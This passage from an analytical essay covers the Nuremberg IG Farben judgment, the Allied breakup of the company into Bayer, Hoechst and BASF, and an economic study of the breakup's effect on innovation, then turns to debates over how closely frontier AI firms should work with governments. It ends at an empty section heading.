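Hebert dissented on slave labour. He would have convicted every member of the managing board, adding 15 men to the five his colleagues found guilty. On this charge he would have acquitted only Gattineau, Kugler and von der Heyde, who had never sat on the board.

Hebert accepted that the regime ruled by terror and that the IG would have preferred German workers, but he did not think terror was why the managers used forced labour. One of them had testified that the company did not object because "we simply did not have enough workers any longer". Hebert concluded that "their will coincided with the governmental solution". In his view, the managers took the workers willingly because the board wanted to keep up production and forced labour was the only way to do it. He regarded this as company policy, tacitly approved by the board. According to the university's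 summary of Hebert (1948), *Dissenting Opinion*, he also thought the managers had a moral duty to depart from the state's solution.

The majority asked what would have happened to a manager who refused, while Hebert asked whether fear of the consequences was why the managers did not refuse. His question seems better, because a threat is a poor excuse for something a person would have done anyway. But it is harder to answer for individuals. A sales director who knew about the forced workers and said nothing may have been frightened or indifferent, and the record often cannot show which.

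### Why the company was not a defendant

The judges noted that the IG itself was not charged but did not explain why. The prosecutors treated it as the tool the managers had used to commit their crimes. Trying it would also have served little practical purpose, because the Allies had confiscated its property in 1945 and already intended to break it up.

Charging only individuals made it harder to assign responsibility, because knowledge was scattered across the company's decentralised plants and many committees, and each man could say that someone else had made the decision. The judges wrote that the IG was "not far behind" the German army in its plundering, but that holding individuals guilty of it was "another matter". On the plunder charge, they convicted nine men and acquitted fourteen.

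The judges had no power to punish IG Farben itself, but they wrote repeatedly that it had violated the Hague Regulations. They evidently thought a company could break international law.

### Early release and return to business

Time already spent in custody counted toward the sentences, so Ilgner and Kugler went free as soon as the trial ended. In January 1951, during the Korean War, the American high commissioner, John McCloy, released the industrialists still in prison. Wiesen's *German Industry and the Third Reich* attributes the releases to the Cold War, because Western leaders wanted experienced businessmen to rebuild West Germany's economy. The eight men convicted only of plunder would have finished their sentences by then. Only the men convicted of slave labour had time left to serve, including Ambros, who had more than three years.

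Several managers returned to the top of the industry. Ter Meer, who had been convicted of plunder and slave labour, became chairman of Bayer's supervisory board in 1956. Jähne chaired the supervisory board at Hoechst, and Wurster, who had been acquitted, ran BASF.

Hörlein, also acquitted, was defending Bayer's reputation within a year of the trial. The memoirs of Richard Willstätter, a Jewish chemist and Nobel laureate who had fled Germany, appeared in 1949 and criticised Carl Duisberg, the IG's first chairman, for antisemitic remarks made in 1924. Wiesen describes how Hörlein campaigned to discredit the late Willstätter until the publishers removed the passage from later editions.

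### Norbert Wollheim's suit

The trial brought the survivors no money. In 1951 Norbert Wollheim, a German Jew who had been a prisoner at Monowitz, sued the IG, which still existed as a company in liquidation. In a civil court he did not have to prove what any particular manager had known. In June 1953 a Frankfurt court held that the company had failed in its duty to protect him and awarded him 10,000 marks.

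The IG appealed, but thousands of other survivors could now bring the same claim. In 1957 it settled for 30 million marks, most of which went to Jewish former prisoners through the Claims Conference, an organisation that negotiates for Holocaust survivors. Individuals generally received no more than 5,000 marks. The Claims Conference then approached Siemens, Krupp and other firms. After years of argument, they made payments that Wiesen calls "meager" and presented them as generosity. A much larger fund, of 10 billion marks from the German government and industry, followed only in 2000, after survivors had sued German companies in American courts.

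### The judgment in modern cases against companies

American courts have since disagreed about what it means that the IG itself was never tried. The Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law, lets foreigners sue in the United States over certain violations of international law. In 2010 a federal appeals court in New York ruled in *Kiobel v. Royal Dutch Petroleum* that companies could not be liable under the statute, partly because Nuremberg had tried the IG's managers and not the IG. The next year another appeals court disagreed in *Flomo v. Firestone*, reasoning that the Allies had punished German companies by dissolving them. The second reading fits the history better, since the Allies had confiscated the IG before they indicted anyone from it. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled out suits against foreign companies under the statute without settling what the Nuremberg trials implied about corporate liability.

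A second dispute is about whether knowing of a buyer's crimes is enough to make a supplier responsible for them. In acquitting the IG's managers of conspiracy, the judges cited American cases holding that a seller does not join a buyer's conspiracy merely by knowing that the buyer will use the goods illegally. France's highest court took a stricter view in 2021, in a case against the cement maker Lafarge, which had paid armed groups including Islamic State to keep a factory in Syria running. The court held that a company can be complicit in crimes against humanity if it knowingly helps those who commit them, even if it only wants to stay in business. Lafarge pleaded guilty in the United States in 2022 to supporting terrorist groups and agreed to pay about $778 million. In late 2025, a Paris court tried the company and several former managers for financing terrorism, in a case separate from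 the inquiry into crimes against humanity.

The Swedish case against the oil company Lundin is closer to the IG's in that it also depends on who took the initiative. Prosecutors accuse two former executives, Ian Lundin and Alex Schneiter, of aiding war crimes in Sudan between 1999 and 2003 by asking the government to secure the company's oil area, knowing that government forces would attack civilians. Both men deny it. Their trial opened in Stockholm in September 2023, and at the end of 2025 neither that court nor the one in Paris had given its verdict.

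## How the Allies divided the company

When the Nuremberg judges gave their verdict on the IG's managers in July 1948, the Allies had held the company's property for three years without agreeing on what to do with it. Its main successors were not all founded until three and a half years later. In that time, an American plan for dozens of small firms gave way to one for three big companies and a few smaller ones.

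### Seizure in four zones

At Potsdam in August 1945 the Allied governments agreed to decentralise the German economy and eliminate its "excessive concentration of economic power". The Americans had already seized the IG's property in their zone on 5 July and the French in theirs on 24 July, and the British followed on 18 November, according to I.G. Farbenindustrie's *Bericht zur RM-Schlußbilanz und DM-Eröffnungsbilanz*, a report on the company in dissolution. In *General Order No. 2*, the U.S. Military Government accused the IG of using its cartels to hold back other countries' industries as part of "Germany's bid for world conquest". The Military Government's *Law No. 55* banned trade in the company's shares and bonds in the American zone.

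The occupiers then tried to act together. On 30 November 1945 the Control Council, their joint governing body, took legal title to everything the IG had owned or controlled in Germany, about 300 plants according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Two New Laws*. The Control Council's *Law No. 9* listed six aims: to make some plants available for reparations, destroy those used only for war, disperse the ownership of the rest, end cartel ties, control research and control production. Four officers, one from each zone, were to agree on policy, and each zone's commander would carry it out. If the officers could not agree, each commander could largely decide for himself.

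The officers' committee stopped work in the spring of 1947, as Joachim Schöne (1950), in *Liquidation statt Neuordnung*, told readers of the German trade unions' monthly. By then the zones had gone different ways:

- The Soviets dismantled some plants and put the rest into Soviet-owned companies. The large works at Leuna, Schkopau and Wolfen later became East German state enterprises.
- The British kept the four Lower Rhine works together. Bayer's company history adds that they left Ulrich Haberland, who had run the group since 1943, in his post.
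- The Americans appointed a separate trustee for each works, who ran it independently under their control.
- The French ran the plants themselves through officers stationed in each one. They also had plans to dismantle equipment at Ludwigshafen and Oppau, according to BASF.

Schöne counted 76 trustees and custodians in the western zones. According to TU Freiberg's *A fresh start*, just over half of IG Farben's assets were in what became East Germany, so the long argument over how to divide the company concerned less than half of its assets.

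### What each government wanted

The American trustbusters wanted many competing firms because they believed concentrated industry had strengthened the dictatorship. Charles Dilley, an official in the Decartelization Branch of OMGUS, wrote that lasting democracy was impossible "unless accompanied by economic freedom". The branch's stated aims were more moderate than its reputation. In a document quoted by Crane, it expected the number of independent companies in Germany to rise only "to a slight extent" and expected sizable industrial units to survive.

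General Lucius Clay, the American military governor, also wanted a competitive economy, but he wanted recovery first. John Stedman, an American lawyer who studied the programme, thought the British mainly wanted to protect their own trade and keep some government control over German industry. The British also became attached to Bayer, the company in their zone. One Allied proposal would have combined the IG's synthetic fibre plants in a new company, taking the Dormagen works from Bayer. Poege reports that the Allies dropped it mainly because the British backed Bayer.

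French officials thought one strong company with ties to French business would be more useful to them than many weak ones. In July 1948 Jean Filippi, an official in the economics ministry, wrote that the goal was "a lasting French influence". German officials wanted companies big enough to export, because the future West German state would have to pay for its imports.

### The career of the Decartelization Branch

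OMGUS set up its Decartelization Branch on 15 December 1945. At its peak the branch had 94 lawyers and investigators, and it listed 70 firms and cartel organisations that it might break up after the IG. The businessmen who ran other parts of OMGUS never supported it. One of them, Lawrence Wilkinson, later testified that he had warned the branch early on that its programme would disrupt Germany's reconstruction.

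James Martin, the head of the branch, resigned in 1947 and told the *New York Times* that "monopolistic American corporations" were protecting their German business partners. Clay denied it. When Martin's successor, Richard Bronson, proposed breaking up makers of ball bearings and locomotives, Clay told him to apply a "rule of reason" aimed at getting Germany "off the back of the American taxpayer". Clay did not mean the antitrust test of the same name, which assesses whether a practice harms competition. Nineteen members of the branch sent Clay a letter of protest, and he promised that the programme would continue, but a reorganisation in 1949 effectively ended it.

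Crane calls the IG's break-up the branch's one substantial achievement and dates it to 1945. That is generous, because Law No. 9 came two weeks before the branch existed and the successor companies came more than two years after the branch closed. At most, the branch could claim that the works in the American zone had been run as separate businesses. Stedman went to the other extreme and called the 1945 break-up "largely theoretical". He wrote in 1950 that the IG's units were working together more closely than they had five years earlier, which Poege considers an exaggeration.

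### The plan for 75 companies

In August 1948 the Americans and British, who had joined their zones into the Bizone, brought Germans into the work by creating the IG Farben Dispersal Panel, or FARDIP, to recommend how to divide the company. Its instructions, which came with lists of future independent units, were to keep the businesses as small as possible. *Sovereignty Trade-Offs between Politics and the Economy*, by the historian Philipp Müller, gives the fullest account of what followed and draws on the panel's papers in Bayer's archive. It cites a German memorandum according to which the instructions meant about 75 companies. Other historians put the number at 50.

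The figure of 75 covered only the Bizone, so it left out Ludwigshafen, and it can't have meant 75 chemical factories. Schöne later went through an official list of 169 IG businesses in the western zones and West Berlin, set aside the non-profit bodies, sales companies and research institutes, and was left with about 20 real production sites. The planners must have intended to split up some works or to count many small businesses that made nothing. At the start of 1949 the works that became Bayer and Hoechst employed about 41,700 people. If these workers had been divided among 75 companies, each would have had roughly 560, or somewhat more with the smaller works in the Bizone included.

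The Allies presented the division as a technical matter and kept German politicians out of it. They refused any official link between FARDIP and the Economic Council, the German authority for the Bizone. Ludwig Erhard, the council's economics director, favoured competition and might have been an ally for the Americans, but he asked for a role without success. The council could still suggest members for FARDIP, and its leaders discussed the names with the IG's directors first. The panel included a trade unionist, but the Allies appointed him in his capacity as a chemist and rejected the unions' nominee without giving a reason.

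Hermann Bücher, a former head of the electrical company AEG and a close friend of Carl Bosch, became chairman at American request. He wrote in April 1950 that he had taken the post "in memory of my friend Carl Bosch" and would do all he could to stop what Bosch had built from falling apart. The other members included Oskar Löhr, who was deputy director at Leverkusen, and Gustav Brecht, who was chairman of Brabag, which made fuel under licence from the IG.

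Müller thinks conviction mattered more than these ties. Bücher had argued in 1927 that modern production cost too much for firms that competed their profits away, and that hindering cartels would "impede progress". He also thought party politicians should have no say in such matters. The Allied ban on contact with elected Germans therefore gave him the kind of independence he had long wanted for business.

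### How FARDIP changed the plan

The ban applied to official contacts, so Bücher privately briefed Hermann Pünder, the chairman of the council's executive, whose office was about 200 yards from his own. German employees in the Allied control office also helped the panel informally.

FARDIP began work early in 1949 and within months told the Allies that it could not keep to their timetable because the currency reform of June 1948 had made the plants' balance sheets hard to assess. The difficulty was at least partly real, since the IG's own opening balance sheet in the new currency came out only after the three successors had been founded. But Bücher was also pleased with the effect, and in January 1950 he wrote to Wilhelm Kalle, a former IG director, that resistance to the Allied lists had prevented the "atomization" of the company.

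The panel used the time to change the standard. It looked for the largest plant that could not be divided and measured the other companies against it, rather than asking how small each business could be. In April 1950 it concluded that Leverkusen could not be divided. Competitors would therefore need to be of similar size to survive, and the works around Frankfurt would have to be combined again.

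Even if Leverkusen could not be divided, Bayer did not necessarily need Dormagen, Elberfeld and Uerdingen, which were separate works. A large competitor also does not always drive out smaller ones, especially when the smaller firms specialise. The people applying the test had a stake in the answer as well. Bücher led the group studying Leverkusen and Hoechst, and Löhr worked at Leverkusen.

The German managers of several works disagreed with the panel and asked for their works to become independent firms, pointing out that their companies had managed on their own before the merger. When the panel considered these requests in July 1950, Bücher and Brecht replied that the works depended on one another's products, that research costs would rise sharply, and that cooperating with other producers would be legally difficult. The requests weaken the claim that German industry as a whole considered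 small companies unworkable, although these managers also stood to gain from running their own firms.

FARDIP also had influence in the new federal government. Bücher presented his early results to Chancellor Konrad Adenauer in person in November 1949. Adenauer often preferred private advice from businessmen to advice from Erhard's ministry. The banker Hermann Josef Abs, one of those advisers, recalled that Adenauer based his decisions about the IG on FARDIP's reports. When Erhard's experts drafted a strict cartel law, FARDIP prepared a rival bill that left the rules for particular companies to later regulations, which it expected to write.

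### Law No. 35 and the three successors

Late in 1949 the Americans, trying to show some progress, announced the sale of Kalle, an IG company near Wiesbaden, as a test case. By April 1950 the plan had failed, and the *New York Times* reported that the Allies were revising or scrapping most of their earlier proposals. The IG's shareholders suggested BASF, Bayer and Hoechst as the natural successors. Schöne reports that the unions suspected the shareholders of offering a three-way split to get their shares exchanged and back on the stock market.

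In August 1950 the Allied High Commission, which had replaced the western military governments, issued Law No. 35. It called for "economically sound and independent companies" and barred anyone from combining two of them without the commission's permission. It also promised compensation to shareholders and other claimants, and set up a German liquidation committee that took instructions from the Allies. The law's stated reason for dividing the IG was the concentration of economic power. The reason given in Law No. 9 had been the company's part in building up Germany's capacity for war, but Schöne thought this justification no longer held after the Nuremberg acquittals.

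The law did not set the number of companies, and France, which had joined the control of the IG in 1949, helped to settle it. German and French officials agreed that French investors would get minority shareholdings, and in return France opposed American demands to split off more plants. The three main companies were founded within eight weeks of one another. The figures for their sales and staff are from I.G. Farbenindustrie's report, and those for Bayer include the film maker Agfa.

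| Company and zone | Founded | Main works | Sales in 1951 (million DM) | Staff, January 1952 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoechst (American) | 7 December 1951 | Höchst, Griesheim, Offenbach, Gersthofen, Bobingen | 638 | 21,172 |
| Bayer (British) | 19 December 1951 | Leverkusen, Elberfeld, Dormagen, Uerdingen | 891 | 30,433 |
| BASF (French) | 30 January 1952 | Ludwigshafen, Oppau | 679 | 26,370 |

BASF had lost Leuna to the Soviet zone and at first kept only its two original factories, according to its *From New Beginnings to the Plastic Age*. Nine smaller companies followed, bringing the total to twelve. Time's *The Heirs of I. G. Farben* reports that the three large companies had absorbed most of the nine by 1954. The two that remained were Hüls, which made synthetic rubber, and Cassella, according to TU Freiberg.

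### Why the Allies gave up the smaller companies

Stedman had been secretary of the committee that investigated the decartelization programme in 1949. He blamed the programme's failure on confused aims, a lack of German support, weak backing from the other Allies, and American officials who had little enthusiasm for antitrust law at home. These reasons all apply to the IG, and they explain why the policy was weak, but not why it ended in three companies of this size.

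Martin thought American business had sabotaged the work, and in *All Honorable Men* (1950) he complained of "the return to power of the industrialists who put the Nazis in". He had seen the disputes from the inside, and Clay did repeatedly side with the businessmen. But American taxpayers were supporting Germany, which gave Clay sufficient reason to do so. The IG also fits Martin's theory poorly. If American companies had been shielding an old partner, the IG should have held together best in the American zone, but the Americans separated its works there and were still asking for more spin-offs after the French had begun to resist. Martin's charge may be more plausible for the dozens of other companies that the branch never managed to break up.

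The historian Raymond Stokes, quoted by Poege, stresses that each western occupier became "increasingly protective" of the IG group in its own zone. This best explains why the Bayer and BASF works were not split up. The British had kept the Lower Rhine works together since 1945, before FARDIP existed, and Ludwigshafen and Oppau were already under a single French administration.

Müller puts more weight on the Allies' decision to exclude elected German politicians, which left the planning to businessmen who opposed the breakup. He shows convincingly how the American plan lost momentum in 1949 and 1950. But he may give FARDIP too much credit. Schöne described its powers as advisory and very limited, noted that the Allied control office had its own German experts, and found no trace of German suggestions in Law No. 35. Delay also helps only if the other side is losing interest. According to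 Time, the Germans dragged out the talks until the western Allies had come to see the Soviet Union as the real enemy and wanted a strong West German chemical industry.

FARDIP probably made the most difference at Hoechst. The Americans had carried out their plan there by running the works separately, yet by 1952 Hoechst had largely reassembled its old group. The Allies could justify allowing this on commercial grounds by comparing Hoechst with Leverkusen, and by then few officials still wanted to oppose it.

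### Shares, patents and the company that remained

The Allies divided the IG without replacing its owners. Shareholders exchanged their IG shares for shares in the successors, so someone who had held one percent of the IG received roughly one percent of each large company. TU Freiberg describes the exchange as the largest securities transaction in Germany and reports that less than a tenth of the western assets had to be sold. Law No. 9 had called for dispersing ownership, but the same investors now owned all three competitors. The companies' independence depended on separate managers and the rule against mergers.

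Patents went mainly to the successor whose works had made the invention, and occasionally to the one using it. BASF received more than 2,200 patents from its own units but only 26 from other units, plus about a hundred joint inventions. The IG's works had been free to use one another's methods, so under this rule alone any successor could have stopped another's production. The Allies therefore gave every successor a free, non-exclusive licence to the IG's patents, which let it keep using processes invented elsewhere in the old firm, even to compete with the inventor.

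What was left stayed in the old company, now called IG Farbenindustrie AG in Liquidation. A company in liquidation exists to collect what it is owed, pay its debts and distribute the rest. IG Farben's largest claims were on property in the east and abroad that it could not reach, and its balance sheet listed these assets only as memorandum items. The liquidators appointed guardians for the property in East Germany, waited for reunification, and hoped to recover the foreign assets that other countries had seized. The company still faced old debts and new claims, including suits by former prisoners that it settled in 1957.

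Shareholders had an interest in keeping IG Farben in existence as a company in liquidation, because they had also received certificates for a share of whatever it recovered. It held its first general meeting since the war in May 1955 and was not dissolved until 2012, more than twenty years after German reunification.

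## What the breakup changed

The Allies had hoped that dividing the IG would prevent rearmament, increase competition and protect democracy from big business. The breakup could have achieved one of these aims without the others. For example, three strong companies might invent more than the IG had, but have just as much influence over ministers and be just as able to make fuel and explosives for an army.

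The evidence is best for invention, because patents can be counted.

### How Poege measured the division

Poege's study uses German patents filed between 1925 and 1961. The patent office sorted inventions into technology classes, 135 of which concerned chemistry. The breakup should have mattered most in classes where several of the future successors had been inventing, and hardly at all where the IG had invented little.

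To measure this, Poege calculated the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for each class from firms' shares of pre-war patents. The IG had 56.45 percent of the patents in dyeing. Squaring that gives 3,187 points, and the other firms' squared shares bring the total to 3,323. If the successors had already been separate firms, the index would have been 944.

| Class | IG's share of patents, 1925–39 | Index with one IG | Index with separate successors | Fall |
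|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indigo-based dyes | 76% | 5,910 | 1,582 | 4,328 |
| Dyeing | 56% | 3,323 | 944 | 2,379 |
| Synthetic plastics | 51% | 2,647 | 869 | 1,778 |
| Pesticides | 31% | 1,078 | 380 | 698 |
| Ammonia and cyanides | 16% | 382 | 211 | 171 |
| Medicines | 15% | 253 | 107 | 146 |

The IG filed its patents from its Frankfurt headquarters, so they do not show which plant an invention came from. But about 90 percent name the inventor, and people then lived close to their work. Poege therefore assigned each inventor to the IG research plant nearest their home, and so to the successor company that later received it.

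The index fell by an average of 1,195 points in the 33 most affected classes and by 23 points in the other 102. The index is based on shares of patents, which can differ a good deal from shares of sales.

### The main result

Poege gave more weight to patents that later patents resembled more closely than earlier ones did, as a rough measure of quality. He left out the war years and 1945–47, when the patent office was closed for most or all of the time. He then estimated:

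ln(patents) = class effect + year effect + β × ln(fall in the index)

The class effect removes lasting differences between fields, and the year effect removes anything that hit all of chemistry equally. Measured against the pre-war years, β was −0.039 in 1948–51 and 0.069 in 1952–61. The difference, 0.107 before rounding of the two parts, is the main result. For a class where the index fell by 200 points, it implies:

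exp(0.107 × ln 200) − 1 = exp(0.567) − 1 ≈ 0.76

Poege gives an increase of 77 percent, presumably calculated from an unrounded coefficient. That is 36.3 more patents per class each year than in classes where the breakup changed nothing.

The logarithm makes small changes appear to have large effects. By the same formula, a fall of only 23 points would mean 40 percent more patents, which is hard to believe. A simpler comparison in Poege's appendix avoids this problem and still implies a large effect, with patents by firms outside the IG rising about 63 percent more in the most affected quarter of classes than in the rest.

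Some of the early increase was probably just a greater willingness to patent. The successors could no longer count on seeing one another's new research, so each had more reason to protect its own. The number of patents jumped right after 1952, but their average quality fell and took a few years to recover. The quality-weighted count rose gradually, which is consistent with companies starting new research that took years to produce results.

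### Why firms outside the IG patented more

German firms with no connection to the IG accounted for most of the increase. Excluding the successors' patents, the coefficient is 0.089, or 60 percent more patents at 200 points. The successors also patented more after 1952 than a weighted combination of electrical companies, mainly Siemens and AEG. This comparison is weaker because there was only one IG.

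Poege thinks other firms gained more by learning from the successors' inventions than they lost from tougher competition, which could have discouraged them from doing research. Another possibility is that the IG had been keeping these firms out of its markets and could no longer do so after the breakup.

To compare these explanations, he matched 355 firms that had patented before the war with trade catalogues listing who sold which chemicals. Firms patented more after 1952 if they worked in the affected technologies, and also if they sold products that competed with the successors' products. When he included both measures, the technology coefficient fell only from 0.053 to about 0.044, while the product coefficient was no longer statistically significant. He concludes that knowledge spread mainly between firms working on similar technology.

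This is suggestive at best. The technology coefficient was significant only at the lenient 10 percent level, and the two measures overlap a lot. A further weakness of the catalogue measure is that several successors may sell the same product simply because it is profitable, as the Yale economist Ederer (2021) noted in *Discussion of "Competition and Innovation"*, a commentary on an earlier draft. Profitable products would also attract research.

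### War damage, dismantling and the loss of the east

Allowing for differences in wartime and postwar losses hardly weakens Poege's result for firms outside the IG. Such losses could matter because the fields the IG dominated might have grown quickly after 1952 if they had further to recover. Poege has no records of bomb damage to individual firms, so he uses the share of homes destroyed in the towns where the patents came from. That share was about a third in both the classes most affected by the breakup and those least affected. The two groups were also similar in how many patents came from the future East Germany, and from non-IG firms on the Allies' dismantling lists.

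| Version of the analysis | Coefficient | Extra patents at 200 points |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.089 | 60% |
| Without plastics | 0.086 | 58% |
| Allowing for wartime destruction | 0.089 | 60% |
| Allowing for dismantling | 0.092 | 63% |
| Allowing for patents from the east and Berlin | 0.104 | 74% |
| Allowing for all three | 0.098 | 68% |

The version without plastics is useful because the Allies restricted parts of that industry until 1951, and lifting those limits could look like an effect of the breakup. The dismantling figures leave out the IG itself because all its works were on the lists, and including them would have produced almost the same measure as the breakup. For the IG's works, Poege therefore has to rely on the historical evidence, which is fairly reassuring. Most of the listed works in the west were to lose only part of their equipment, and in 1952 Bayer still sold every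 substance on the dismantling list for Leverkusen.

The effect of the royalty-free licences is harder to separate from that of the division, because they covered the same fields. Other economists have found that invention increased after AT&T had to license its Bell patents in 1956. The IG licences went to the successors and IG subsidiaries, so they cannot directly explain why unconnected firms patented more. But they made it easier for the successors to compete, so the division might have had a smaller effect without them.

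The IG may also have picked fields that would have grown after 1952 even if it had stayed whole. Poege's best answer is a second measure, based only on how evenly the IG's own patents were spread over the British, French and American zones. This removes the effect of how much the IG had invested in a field. The zone borders had nothing to do with the prospects of any kind of chemistry, yet classes where they split the IG's research more evenly still gained more. An increase of one standard deviation in this measure went with about 20 percent more patents.

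A more serious concern is that much of the domestic gain could be a late recovery. In the appendix estimates, patenting by inventors in Germany had fallen well behind in the affected classes in 1948–51, with a coefficient of −0.109 relative to before the war. In 1952–61 the coefficient was 0.030, too small to distinguish from zero. Poege points out that the catching up began only after the breakup, and that patenting in the affected classes kept rising while it slowly fell in the rest of chemistry. This is evidence against a recovery from bomb damage, but weaker evidence against a recovery that Allied controls had held back until 1951.

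Poege suggests his estimates may be too low because the successors had the same shareholders and so had less reason to harm one another. The domestic figures suggest they may be too high. The division probably increased invention, but by less than 77 percent.

Ederer also doubts that the Allies acted for military reasons rather than to increase competition. The wording of their 1950 law supports him, but this barely weakens the study, which depends on where the Allies divided the company, not why. He likes the paper but warns, more importantly, that it does not show that breaking up any dominant company would help innovation. Poege's CV of May 2024 still lists the paper as a working paper, which the *American Economic Review* had rejected with an invitation to resubmit.

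### How the successors fared

The successors prospered, but so did West German industry. By the early 1950s, the successors' combined sales and the share they exported were back at mid-1930s levels. Chemical output then grew about as fast as the whole economy until the 1960s, when its growth sped up.

IG Farben's successors had lost a good deal abroad. Bayer's *Reconstruction and the "Economic Miracle" (1951–1974)* says the company had to rebuild its foreign business after losing its foreign assets and patents for the second time. In the later 1950s, Time put West Germany's share of the world chemical trade at 14 percent, compared with 24 percent for the whole of Germany in 1938. Cut off from suppliers in the east, the successors paid up to three times as much as American firms for some raw materials. But by 1968, according to Time's *Germany the Big Mix*, Bayer, Hoechst and BASF together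 accounted for more than half of West Germany's chemical production, and Bayer alone had sales of $1.8 billion.

It is less clear how hard the successor firms competed. Müller describes a tacit division of labour that let them make nitrogen, plastics, synthetic fibres and paint chemicals without fighting over markets. Their boards stayed in touch and kept making agreements. But Poege's catalogues show some direct competition. In 1952 Bayer and Hoechst both sold the active ingredient of aspirin, and BASF and Bayer both sold phthalic anhydride, a raw material for dyes and plastics. According to Ederer's summary, Poege's earlier draft also found that new suppliers entered the market and prices fell.

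The patents help reconcile these accounts. The successors kept working in the same technology classes, but their patent texts became less alike after 1952. The companies seem to have looked for different products in the same fields, which would have weakened price competition while leaving plenty of rivalry in research.

### Business influence after the division

On Müller's account, the American hope for a state independent of business did not come true. Adenauer consulted FARDIP, which even drafted a bill on employees' rights in company management. He also consulted a "small circle" of industrialists that included Fritz Berg, president of the main industrial association, and he kept his party's members of parliament out of economic decisions when he could. Business resistance delayed a West German competition law for years, and it came into force only in 1958.

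Most of this happened before the successors were independent, so it is good evidence of how businessmen influenced the breakup, but it can't show whether their influence would have been greater if the IG had survived. A better test would compare how often the government gave way to the chemical industry with how often it gave way to an industry the Allies had left alone.

The breakup may have made little difference to the industry's political influence. All three successors needed exports, and companies that want the same thing can lobby through an association. Each was also large enough to present its own growth as a national interest. Bayer's chairman, Kurt Hansen, told Time in 1968, "Germany has to be economically independent, or we'll have no say in our future."

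Still, lobbying an elected government is a much smaller danger than the one the American trustbusters had feared. West Germany remained a democracy, and the competition law passed. Time predicted that the law would hinder any attempt to reassemble the IG. But the breakup doesn't deserve much credit for the survival of democracy, because the Allies left Siemens and AEG whole, and those two firms dominated the electrical industry.

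### Could the successors have armed a state?

The breakup itself destroyed no factories. BASF kept the high-pressure works at Ludwigshafen and Oppau, where IG Farben's fuel technology had begun, and any extra research after 1952 would also have been useful to an army. Ederer says that if the Allies wanted to cripple the German war machine, the breakup probably had "the opposite effect".

Other measures had already changed far more than the breakup did. The new borders left the fuel plant at Leuna and the rubber plant at Schkopau in the Soviet zone, and the Auschwitz works and the nerve agent factory at Dyhernfurth in Poland. In the west, the Allies banned the production of synthetic fuel and almost all synthetic rubber until 1951, and kept their ban on explosives and poison gas after that. The dismantling at BASF's works eventually affected only synthetic fuel and plastics.

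Cheap oil then removed the commercial case for making gasoline from coal. By 1957 Bayer was founding a company with the German branch of BP to make chemicals from oil. But oil had also been cheap in 1933, when the Nazi government backed Leuna anyway. By the 1950s West Germany depended on its allies for both trade and defence. It joined the world trade agreement GATT in 1951 and NATO in 1955, and its government was not preparing to fight a war without imports. This change probably did more to remove the danger than the price of oil did, and much more than the division of the IG.

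The breakup may have made it harder for one company to finance a project like Leuna. The IG had covered Leuna's early losses with profits from dyes and medicines. After 1952 much of that income went to Bayer and Hoechst, so BASF would have struggled to invest as heavily in an unprofitable fuel. This would matter if a company had to develop a military technology before any government asked for it, as the IG did in the 1920s, but much less once a government was determined to have the fuel, since it could make separate companies fund it together, as the Nazis had with Brabag.

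## Positions on how close frontier AI firms and states should be

In current arguments about frontier AI firms, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, some people mainly fear the power of the firms, and others fear the power of the state over them. Both worries also appear in the debate over the IG.

A government can restrain a frontier AI firm, for instance by blocking the release of a dangerous model. It can also direct the firm's output by deciding what the firm makes, for whom and on what terms. Many people want more of one of these powers and less of the other, so ranking the positions by how much state involvement they favour would be misleading.

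### The case for close partnership

Armies will want the most capable AI, and private firms build it. Supporters of partnership conclude that democracies should work closely with these firms before a rival state gets ahead. Alex Karp and Nicholas Zamiska of Palantir, which sells software to the American military, argued in *The Technological Republic* (2025) that Silicon Valley owes its country help with defence.

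Palantir profits from such help, and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has also profited from it. But in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive wrote that the company gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He also wrote of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies.

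Partnership keeps the firms private and competing, so a government that dislikes one supplier can go to another. It does not settle who decides what the military may do with a model it has bought. In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every AI contract allow "any lawful use". The best argument for this is that voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. Amodei replies that the law has fallen behind. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

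### Control without ownership, and public ownership

Some researchers expect the American government to gain control of frontier firms step by step without buying them, which they call "soft nationalization". It might start with reporting rules and resident inspectors, then add licences for large training runs, approval of customers and government seats on company boards. The idea began as a forecast, but there is a good case for it as a policy. Several leading developers belong to some of the world's largest companies, so a takeover would be slow and expensive and could damage the research. The government could probably meet most security needs with much less control. American nuclear power already works a little like this, with government inspectors stationed at privately owned reactors.

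The danger is that Congress may never vote on the overall relationship, because each step toward it is small. The US government has already gone further with chips than with AI models, taking a stake of about 10 percent in the chip maker Intel in August 2025.

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders support full public ownership of the two companies, but only if investors abandon them first. They argue that frontier models are expensive to train, lose their value within months and compete with free models that are nearly as good. Under their proposal, the government would divide each collapsed company in two. Its research would go to national laboratories overseen by Congress, and its data centres would become regulated utilities, like water or electricity. Switzerland,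 Spain and Singapore already run public AI labs.

Such laboratories could publish their models, refuse advertising and avoid duplicating one another's training runs. But the proposal gives no reason to nationalise companies that prosper. It would also give the state both kinds of power. Schneier and Sanders rely on Congress to keep the laboratories accountable, yet Hegseth, not Congress, set the terms for military AI in 2026. A government laboratory would have had little chance of refusing him unless a law already banned the use he wanted.

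### The case for dispersing power

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues in *How Progress Ends* (2025) that centralised systems are good at scaling up a known technology, while discovery needs many independent people trying different things. On this view, a government that ties itself to a few favoured firms risks losing the variety that produced its lead. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of big technology companies, is more concerned with accountability. Its report *Artificial Power* (2025) argues that talk of a race with China helps the largest firms win public support and avoid regulation.

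Others would limit the state. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) objects in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties have used a law meant for wartime to subsidise industries they favour. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein wants Congress, rather than the Pentagon or a company, to write the rules for military AI.

Competition policy alone would not protect a firm that refuses a government demand. If five companies can supply a good model, the government can easily replace the one that objects, and each company knows this. Having more, smaller firms would reduce their power over the state but might increase the state's power over each of them. Dispersing power therefore requires legal limits on the government as well as on the firms.

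### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

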